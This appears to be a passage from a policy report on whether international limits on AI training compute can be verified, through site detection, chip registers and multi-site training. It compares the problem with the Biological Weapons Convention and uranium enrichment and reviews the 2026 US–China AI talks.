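| 1.1-fold | 1.3-fold | 58 MW | 34 MW | 6.4 years |
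| 1.6-fold | 1.3-fold | 33 MW | 11 MW | 3.1 years |
| 3-fold | 1.4-fold | 12 MW | 1.3 MW | 19 months |
| 3-fold | 1.6-fold | 9.5 MW | 0.9 MW | 18 months |
| 10-fold | 1.4-fold | 1.9 MW | 0.04 MW | 10 months |
| 60-fold | 1.6-fold | 0.1 MW | 0.0001 MW | 6 months |

The bottom row isn't believable over three years, since 0.0001 megawatts is about 100 watts, a fraction of what one H100 draws. It may fairly describe some shorter periods. With *a* between three and ten, a capability that first takes 100 megawatts would stay above 10 megawatts for between ten and nineteen months. One that first takes a gigawatt would stay above that level for about twice as long.

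There is also some evidence that small runs benefit less from efficiency gains than large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which Gundlach co-wrote, compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3×10^16 FLOP. According to the 2026 conference version, improvements that grow with scale in this way account for close to 90% of the efficiency gains up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, and small models have progressed much more slowly than researchers had assumed.

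If that is right, an agreement that stopped runs from growing would also remove much of what has made training look more efficient every year. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the original 2025 paper extrapolates from them to runs 100,000 times larger. The experiments also leave out better data and the later stages of training. Scher and Thiergart point to the opposite risk, that AI systems may take over much of the research and speed it up.

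### Where site detection gives out

Koopmanschap and Barten ask which parts of an AI agreement would stop working as the compute needed for a violation falls. They start from the premise that any set of chips large enough to break the agreement must be monitored. They divide the work into three tasks and sort the measures from eight published proposals by task.

| Task | Kinds of measure | Most common measure | Effect of a lower threshold |
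|---|---|---|---|
| Stop monitored chips from breaking the rules | 15 | On-site inspectors (7 of 8 proposals) | Costs more but still works |
| Bring every new chip under monitoring | 11 | Chip registry (7 of 8) | Mostly still works |
| Find existing chips outside monitoring | 8 | Satellite images (6 of 8) | Stops working |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the proposals focus on sites that inspectors already know about. Two of the eight proposals, one by Al Ramiah and colleagues and one by Aguirre, have no entry under finding hidden chips.

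They think the technology would be good enough to monitor known chips. Inspectors would combine cameras, power and network measurements, security features in the chips, and reruns of declared work. If doubts remained, they could cut the power to the building. These methods would work as well for a hundred chips as for a hundred thousand, although a lower threshold covers more owners and costs more.

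If inspectors also followed every new chip from the factory to a monitored building, they would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

Monitoring is weakest at locating small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten find that sites are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide them. Below that size, detection gets much worse because the cooling equipment is less distinctive, and 100 H100-equivalents fit into a 12-metre container with no noticeable cooling outside. Small sites also employ fewer people and leave fewer documents.

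Two less familiar detection methods don't make up for the smaller footprint. Agencies that intercept communications would see little of a training run, because the distinctive traffic stays on the cluster's internal network. Sensors for vibration, sound or electromagnetic emissions have to be near the building, so they can be used to confirm a suspicion about a site but not to search a country. They could be most useful for checking underground sites.

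All of this assumes that the owner isn't hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten say that hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents "cannot be ruled out", though they consider the upper end of that range difficult to conceal. The 16,000 H100s in the opening example fall within that range.

The 10,000 figure is less certain than it looks because it rests on Clymer's classifier alone. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one test can show that detection is possible at that size, but not that it is impossible below it, and that inspectors with more time might find smaller sites. They also call the effect of deliberate concealment very uncertain. They don't analyse how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, or what would happen after someone detected a violation. They also set aside legal and commercial objections, which could stop a scheme long before technical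 limits did.

Equating 10,000 H100-equivalents with a 10-megawatt site is also a problem, because 10,000 actual H100s would need 18 to 21 megawatts with all overheads. The amount of cooling equipment depends on how much heat a site produces, so the detection limit is better expressed in megawatts. If energy efficiency improves 1.4-fold a year, a 10-megawatt site would hold 2.7 times as much computing capacity in three years. The amount of compute that fits into a hard-to-find building would therefore keep rising even if detection got no worse.

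### Treaty proposals and the detection limit

Four of the eight proposals set compute thresholds. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), another MIRI publication, proposes the strictest. Its draft treaty, led by the United States and China, would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. It would also ban keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored building.

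*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues) proposes a ban on training runs above 10^25 operations. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre) propose a ban above 10^27 and licences from 10^25. The next table shows how many H100s a run would need to reach each threshold in 90 days, using eight-bit numbers at 40% utilisation.

| Proposal | Training banned above | H100s needed to reach it | Site power | Cluster size at which licensing or monitoring starts |
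|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 160 | 0.3 MW | More than 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | 1,600 | 3 MW | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 160,000 | 290–340 MW | 10^17 FLOP/s (about 50 H100s) |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 160,000 | 290–340 MW | 10^18 FLOP/s (about 500 H100s) |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would take about four years to perform 10^27 FLOP, but only a day and a half to perform 10^24. Looking for large buildings could therefore help enforce the bans at 10^27, but it would be almost no help in enforcing the stricter bans or any of the licensing rules.

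Bans set at 10^27 FLOP would become harder to monitor if governments wanted them to keep covering the same capabilities. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that thresholds have to come down as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency triples each year, training that takes 10^27 FLOP now would take about 6×10^25 in two and a half years, which 10,000 H100s can do in 90 days. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the requirement would fall that far in less than 15 months.

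Scher and colleagues chose a low threshold because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take. They note that two near-frontier models of 2025, DeepSeek-R1 (about 4×10^24 FLOP) and gpt-oss-120b (about 5×10^24 FLOP), were only slightly above it. Training either model would have taken 650 to 810 H100s for 90 days and less than 2 megawatts. Each used less than a quarter of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, released in 2023. Developers can already train models this capable at sites that a satellite search would probably miss.

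The draft treaty combines supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, intelligence, whistleblowers and inspections, so it doesn't depend on such a search. It then gathers the chips into monitored buildings. The 16-chip limit complements the ban, since 16 H100s would need about two and a half years to perform 10^24 FLOP. To slow the fall in the compute that training requires, the treaty would also restrict some research on algorithms. This rule is much more intrusive, because research needs no large building and governments would have to monitor what scientists work on.

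### Training across several sites

Developers have begun to consider linking data centres because one place may not have enough electricity for a training run. Epoch AI and EPRI expect the largest run of 2030 to need 4 to 16 gigawatts, but the largest site that Epoch AI tracks should have less than 2.3 gigawatts of IT power in 2028. In October 2025, Jaime Sevilla and Anton Troynikov of Epoch AI described how a 10-gigawatt run could use a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometres. They expected developers to build multi-gigawatt sites before resorting to this.

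Distance makes synchronised training harder. Links between cities carry less data and have longer delays than links inside a building, so chips would spend more time waiting for each other's results. Low-bandwidth methods reduce this waiting by having sites exchange less data or exchange it less often.

In June 2026, Epoch AI called clusters that span several campuses "uncommon" and said that developers had demonstrated them only below the frontier. A frontier run spread across campuses might still work, but there is no good public evidence that it would be as efficient as one in a single cluster.

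Linking a company's own large campuses would hide very little. In the 10-gigawatt example, each site would average more than 800 megawatts, about as much as Stargate Abilene has now, so observers would still see all of them. But they could no longer use the capacity of the largest site as an upper limit on the size of the largest training run.

Training spread over many small sites would be a bigger problem for detection. The run would need at least as many chips and as much electricity as before, and probably more because chips would spend time waiting for other sites. But no single building would stand out, so site searches would be less effective. Baker and colleagues therefore want verification to rule out large scattered collections of AI chips as well as hidden data centres.

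Tracking would then depend more on chip records, for which location matters less. If 16,000 chips are missing from a register, the gap is the same whether they are in one building or many. This makes the register more valuable and its mistakes more serious.

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that chip tracking does not fail at any particular size, although they accept that a small number of chips is easier to divert. The sampling formula from the section on chip records shows how many more checks a smaller diversion would require. If the 160 chips needed to reach 10^24 FLOP were missing from a register of 20 million, detecting this with 95% confidence would take about 375,000 checks, a hundred times as many as for 16,000 missing chips. At Shavit's rate, 375 inspectors would need a year to do them. If clerical errors affected even 0.5% of the entries, the register would contain 100,000 innocent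 discrepancies to sort through, over 600 for every diverted chip.

Chip records would also stop helping if training no longer needed AI chips. Shavit's register excludes gaming chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics chips out of their analysis. In the extreme case, according to *The Closing Window*, one consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model, and governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible. Nobody knows whether or when training will become that efficient.

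## Why AI training is said to be easier to police than bioweapons research

If one consumer graphics chip could train a dangerous model, AI would be about as hard to police as biological weapons, which most governments have banned for half a century without agreeing on a way to check. For now, training a frontier model takes a building that anyone can photograph from space. Some advocates of limits on AI treat this as the decisive difference between the two technologies. Set out in steps, their argument is:

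1. Training a frontier model takes thousands of scarce chips and many megawatts of power.
2. Outsiders can observe chips and power on that scale.
3. A biological weapons programme needs neither.
4. Governments could therefore verify a limit on AI training, although they cannot verify the ban on biological weapons.

Sastry and colleagues argued for the first two steps by calling compute detectable, excludable, quantifiable and concentrated, but they were comparing it with data, algorithms and talent, not with pathogens. Campaigners for a pause in AI development argue more briefly that governments can track chip sales, and that a large cluster is hard to hide because it needs so much energy and such specialised buildings. That argument doesn't mention biological weapons either. The comparison is at most implied, and the evidence about bioweapons comes from arms control specialists, most of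 whom weren't writing about AI training.

Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* gives three reasons why governments have resisted inspections of their biological laboratories. Weapons work often looks the same as legitimate research, the laboratories hold commercial secrets, and staff can clean up quickly. The first two problems also apply to AI data centres. Only the third is clearly different, because a data centre's owner can't remove a 30-megawatt building before inspectors arrive, although they can give its chips a new task within minutes.

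### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its nearly 190 member states promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification. Whether an agent is legal can therefore depend on whether it is held for vaccine research or for a weapons programme.

The convention created no inspectorate. The United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the Soviet Union opposed inspections on its territory. Western governments accepted a treaty without inspections partly because they doubted that germ weapons had much military use. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member has a veto. Members are also supposed to exchange annual reports on relevant laboratories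 and activities. Georgetown Security Studies Review cites an official count of 113 such reports, 74 of which the governments concerned kept restricted, so the public can read reports from about a fifth of the membership.

The Soviet Union was one of three governments that kept the treaty's official texts, yet it built the largest biological weapons programme in history while the treaty was in its care. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian pharmaceutical organisation founded in the early 1970s. Its former deputy head, Ken Alibek, said it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and for years some American scientists found that plausible. The programme came to light mainly through people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who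 ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989, and Alibek moved to the United States in 1992.

The Soviet programme Biopreparat is a counterexample to the claim that a biological weapons programme has no footprint. It had big buildings, industrial fermenters and a workforce as large as a town's, and American intelligence had suspected some Soviet sites for years. But a large footprint proves little if lawful work could also have produced it, and every Biopreparat building had an innocent explanation because vaccine plants need fermenters too. When American and British experts visited four of its institutes in January 1991, they left convinced that the work was offensive, but their hosts denied it.

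Supply records can sometimes help expose biological weapons work too, as they did in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors had far more access than any arms treaty would have given them, yet for four years they couldn't prove that Iraq had made biological weapons. Then suppliers' records showed that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria. Its hospitals could not have used nearly that much, and Iraq could not account for some 17 tonnes. Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had produced biological agents, and admitted more after a senior official defected the following month. The inspectors had compared supplies with known uses, much as the production balance does for chips. Their success depended on a large programme, cooperative foreign suppliers and a defeated country that was obliged to answer questions.

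The claim fits small groups better. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s and released material around Tokyo. The police understood what had happened only after the sect's nerve-gas attack on the underground in 1995. A small laboratory was easy to miss but was not enough to make an effective weapon. The biological releases had no known victims, even though Aum had money, trained scientists and several years. A small laboratory may now be enough, since biotechnology has become cheaper and, as Georgetown Security Studies Review warns, AI could lower the technical barriers further.

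Governments did try to add inspections. In the early 1990s an expert group reviewed 21 possible verification measures and concluded that some could be useful in combination. Negotiations on a legally binding protocol began in 1995. The 2001 draft would have required members to declare certain sites, accept visits to them and submit to investigations by a new international body. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, and the talks collapsed. American officials said that the checks would not catch cheats and would put biodefence and commercial secrets at risk. Supporters replied that imperfect checks would still deter cheating.

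The Biological Weapons Convention lacks verification partly because a powerful member decided that the drawbacks of the available checks outweighed their benefits. A powerful member of an AI treaty could make the same decision, even if AI is technically easier to monitor.

### The biological talks in 2026

Members returned to the subject in 2022, when they set up a working group on strengthening the convention, with compliance and verification as one of its seven topics. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a set of daily reports from Geneva, notes that people often call the convention weak because it lacks formal verification. It gives the convention a good part of the credit for the fact that biological weapons have not spread as widely as many commentators feared. A ban can influence states that nobody inspects, but its effect is hard to separate from that of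 the weapons' poor military reputation.

The draft proposes another group to discuss verification further. In August 2026 delegates argued over its possible topics. An automatic transcript published by the United Nations records a proposal to cover prohibited activities; agents and toxins, including their quantities; and equipment and means of delivery. The speaker had tried not to "prescribe too much" to the experts. The United States asked whether any arrangements would be legally binding, and India wanted them to apply equally to every member.

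By the end of the week the delegates had settled nearly all of this passage. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports formal or informal agreement on 93.5% of the whole draft. But the group works by consensus, so disagreement over the remainder could block the whole draft, and Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions. An Italian ambassador who had chaired the 2022 conference warned that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding". Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that controls on transfers of materials and technology remained deeply contested. Delegates had five negotiating days left, 7–11 December, before a review conference in 2027. A deal would be an agreement to discuss verification, a quarter of a century after the protocol failed.

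In September 2025, President Trump promised the UN General Assembly that the United States would pioneer "an AI verification system that everyone can trust" for the Biological Weapons Convention. According to Georgetown Security Studies Review, software could usefully compare governments' reports with scientific papers, purchases and budgets, and flag sudden changes for a human analyst. But it couldn't give anyone the right to enter a laboratory, and it would scrutinise open countries most closely because they publish the most data. Epoch AI's map of data centres has a similar bias, since its sources are best for the United States.

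### Uranium, where the footprint shrank

In bioweapons research, the evidence for verification is ambiguous from the start. Uranium enrichment is more like AI training because it once had an enormous and quite distinctive footprint, then lost most of it.

Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3–5%, and weapons typically use about 90%. Enrichment plants raise the share, and engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). The early method, gaseous diffusion, pumped uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers, each separating the two forms very slightly. This took about 2,500 kilowatt-hours per SWU. A modern gas centrifuge, which spins the gas so that the heavier form moves outwards, takes about 50.

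| | Gaseous diffusion | Modern centrifuges |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity per SWU | 2,500 kWh | 50 kWh |
| Average power for 10.8 million SWU a year | 3,100 MW | 62 MW |
| Average power for 5,000 SWU a year | 1.4 MW | 0.03 MW |

The larger output is from Georges Besse, a French diffusion plant that closed in 2012 and could use most of the electricity from three neighbouring reactors. The smaller is a common estimate of the work needed to turn natural uranium into enough material for one bomb. In practice nobody would have built a diffusion plant that small, because the process needs thousands of stages. Centrifuges can produce enough material for one bomb a year using about as much electricity as 25 American homes.

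Electricity use was a useful clue to uranium enrichment while diffusion was the only method in large-scale use. In the late 1950s, American analysts estimated the electricity supply to Soviet nuclear plants in the Urals, partly from a photograph of a control room published in a Soviet magazine. But to estimate enrichment from electricity, an analyst has to know which machines are using it. The Soviet Union began to switch to centrifuges around 1960 and kept the change secret for decades. An analyst who still assumed diffusion would have greatly underestimated how much enrichment a given supply could support. The estimates for Huawei's Horinger site have the same weakness, because cooling equipment indicates how much power the site uses but not which chips are using it.

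Once enrichment needed less power, verification came to depend on other evidence. An Iranian exile group exposed the centrifuge site at Natanz in 2002. Western intelligence agencies found another near Qom, which their leaders made public in 2009. In 2003 German and Italian authorities stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. At declared plants, IAEA inspectors weigh the uranium, watch the equipment with cameras and wipe surfaces to collect particles, which can reveal how highly the material has been enriched. Inspectors of AI training could count chips as IAEA inspectors weigh uranium. They would have no equivalent of the wipe test, however, because a chip keeps no trace of a past training run unless somebody has designed it to keep a log.

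The fiftyfold saving in uranium came from one change of technology, and the new machines took decades to spread. The power needed for a fixed AI capability falls fiftyfold in two and a half years if, each year, training gets three times more efficient and chips do 1.6 times as much work per watt. But a bomb needs roughly the same material as it did decades ago, while the best AI models keep improving. A country that wants the best model in the world still needs a huge site, even if last year's model would now take far less power. The uranium precedent is therefore a warning mainly for rules meant to prevent anyone from gaining a particular capability, and is less of a problem for an agreement to slow the largest training runs.

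### Capacity, purpose and copies

AI and biology differ most in how capacity is built. No company dominates the supply of biological equipment as TSMC dominates the making of advanced chips. Fermenters, incubators and growth media have many makers and lawful buyers, and a weapons laboratory can work with equipment that a hospital or brewery might own. By contrast, a cluster big enough for a frontier training run uses parts from a few plants and takes many months to build. Public analysts have missed some sites and have a poor record below 10 megawatts, but an observer still has much better evidence about a state's capacity for frontier training than about its capacity to make pathogens.

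Evidence of purpose is much weaker. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) observes that a single model can switch within a day from legal work to phishing emails to protein design. The switch would not change anything an inspector could count. If a treaty banned training models for cyberattack or weapons design, its inspectors would be in much the same position as the experts who visited Biopreparat in 1991.

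A treaty on AI could limit the amount of compute used in a training run instead of banning a purpose. A developer who exceeded the limit would break the rule whether the model was meant for medicine or for war, so inspectors would have to prove the size of the run but not the motive for it. A biological rule of this kind is hard to write because living cultures multiply, and a laboratory that complied with a limit on Monday could exceed it by the end of the week. Much of the advantage claimed for AI therefore comes from how the rule is written. The drawback is that the amount of compute is only a rough guide to danger.

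The contrast disappears once training has finished. Training the model with 400 billion weights took 3.6×10^25 FLOP, which would occupy about 5,800 H100s for 90 days. At eight bits per weight, the finished model is a file of about 400 gigabytes. It fits in the memory of one server with eight H100s, which draws around 10 kilowatts, and a one-gigabit internet connection can carry a copy in under an hour. Serving millions of customers would still take large data centres, but a thief who wanted to use the model against a single target might need only that one server.

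Once trained, a model is more like a sample of a virus than a chip factory. Small samples are hard to keep track of even when everyone wants to. In 2014 workers found vials of smallpox, apparently from the 1950s, in a storeroom at a US government laboratory near Washington, although by international agreement only two laboratories in the world were supposed to hold the virus. A model is even harder to contain if its developer publishes the weights. According to Dodge and Hochberg, companies including Microsoft, Amazon, Tencent and Huawei had built DeepSeek's R1 model into their services within days or weeks of its release. Inspecting data centres could not have reversed that. A limit on training has to work before the trained model exists, or at least before anyone copies it.

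### The case against AI arms control

In a paper published in July 2026, Dodge and Hochberg reject the whole idea of policing AI training. Dodge works at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. A note at the end of the paper discloses that Claude 4.7 largely wrote the section on the state of AI, which contains most of what they say about verification, and that the section's ideas came from one author's conversation with it. The arguments still deserve an answer.

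Critics' main objection is political. They expect China to sign an agreement, ignore it at home and benefit while American courts and regulators make American companies comply. They also argue that China is behind in chips and leading models, so a rule that slowed everyone would help it catch up. They cite Germany's breaches of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet record on arms treaties. They also contend that under a ban, a country that cheats keeps learning about the weapon after those that comply have stopped.

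The Soviet biological weapons programme is about the best evidence available to those who think a ban would be futile. The United States closed its own programme and kept to the Biological Weapons Convention, while the Soviet Union secretly expanded its work for nearly two decades. But the convention had no inspectors, so the case is better evidence that unverified bans are dangerous than that verified bans are futile. The Treaty of Versailles is harder to answer. Dodge and Hochberg point out that other governments knew about Germany's violations but lacked the will to act, a problem that better satellite images or chip counts would not solve.

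They are less convincing on whether verification is technically possible. They write that computing time, model weights, engineering talent and electricity are not "amenable to inspections or ceilings". This is right about weights and largely right about talent, but too sweeping for computing time and electricity, which cloud companies and utilities already measure to bill customers. They also claim that companies' secrets make effective verification impossible, but inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention have visited commercial chemical plants since 1997, under rules that protect trade secrets. Model weights may be more sensitive than a chemical process, because a copy gives away the whole product.

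They instead want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and skilled people. But this policy depends on many of the same facts as verification: few suppliers, traceable hardware and some knowledge of who uses it. They concede that some buyers evade enforcement, citing the Singapore fraud case and a Reuters review of tender documents, in which at least eleven Chinese organisations sought restricted American chips through cloud services. If such evasion would ruin a treaty, it also weakens an embargo. However, an embargo does not need China's permission, and one that stops most of the chips still slows a rival down, whereas a treaty that misses one large cluster may have missed the violation that mattered.

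Most people who think verification could work accept that China and the United States would have reasons to cheat. Koopmanschap and Barten trust the technology for monitoring known sites, while Baker and colleagues would rely on staff interviews and whistleblowers until the technology improves. The history of Biopreparat gives some support to that plan, because insiders revealed work that had not been evident from the buildings. It also shows the risk of depending on insiders, since Pasechnik did not defect until 14 years after the convention took effect.

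A treaty on AI might need fewer signatures than the one on biological weapons, because two countries and their partners control so much of the world's advanced computing. Iran, which could hold up the Geneva talks in 2026, couldn't do much to obstruct an American–Chinese agreement on frontier clusters. That advantage may not last. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the West's control over key inputs has a half-life of five to ten years, and they think good policy could make it ten. They would use the time to stay ahead, though someone who thought neither side could safely win the race would use it to negotiate.

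### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk, but about something much looser than a limit on training. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Trump administration calls AI in general "super intelligence", or SI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said that the two countries would use the dialogue to share testing methods and create a direct channel for warnings about serious AI incidents (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

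A warning channel is useful only if both sides know when to use it. Two days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The channel would also depend on each government being willing to report its own accidents, which makes it more like the annual reports under the Biological Weapons Convention than like an inspection.

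Trump and Xi Jinping met on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI and not to let AI conduct major military actions autonomously. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. The Chinese account is vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua, which reported that Xi called for the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

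According to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and moderate safety regulations that he and Xi both wanted. He also said he would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". VOA reports that he opposed any "globalist regulation" of the technology, while Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development. No public account of the summit describes a limit on training compute, an exchange of chip records or a right to inspect a data centre.

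Bessent said that competition would continue. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he says that Washington is tightening its limits on advanced chips and on Chinese access to chips abroad. He adds that China has ordered few of the H200s it may buy under licence because it is trying to build its own chip industry. A move to domestic chips could make a later agreement harder to check, because outsiders can study the plants and company accounts that Nvidia's chips pass through, whereas estimates of Huawei's output are much rougher.

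AI's physical footprint is almost no help in checking the rule that the two leaders reportedly chose, a promise to keep a person involved in military decisions. That promise concerns software and procedure inside a command post. A satellite can't show whether an officer weighed a machine's recommendation or simply approved it, and the same chips would run either way. Checking would require access to some of the most secret systems that either country has, which would be harder to grant than the laboratory visits that the United States turned down in 2001.
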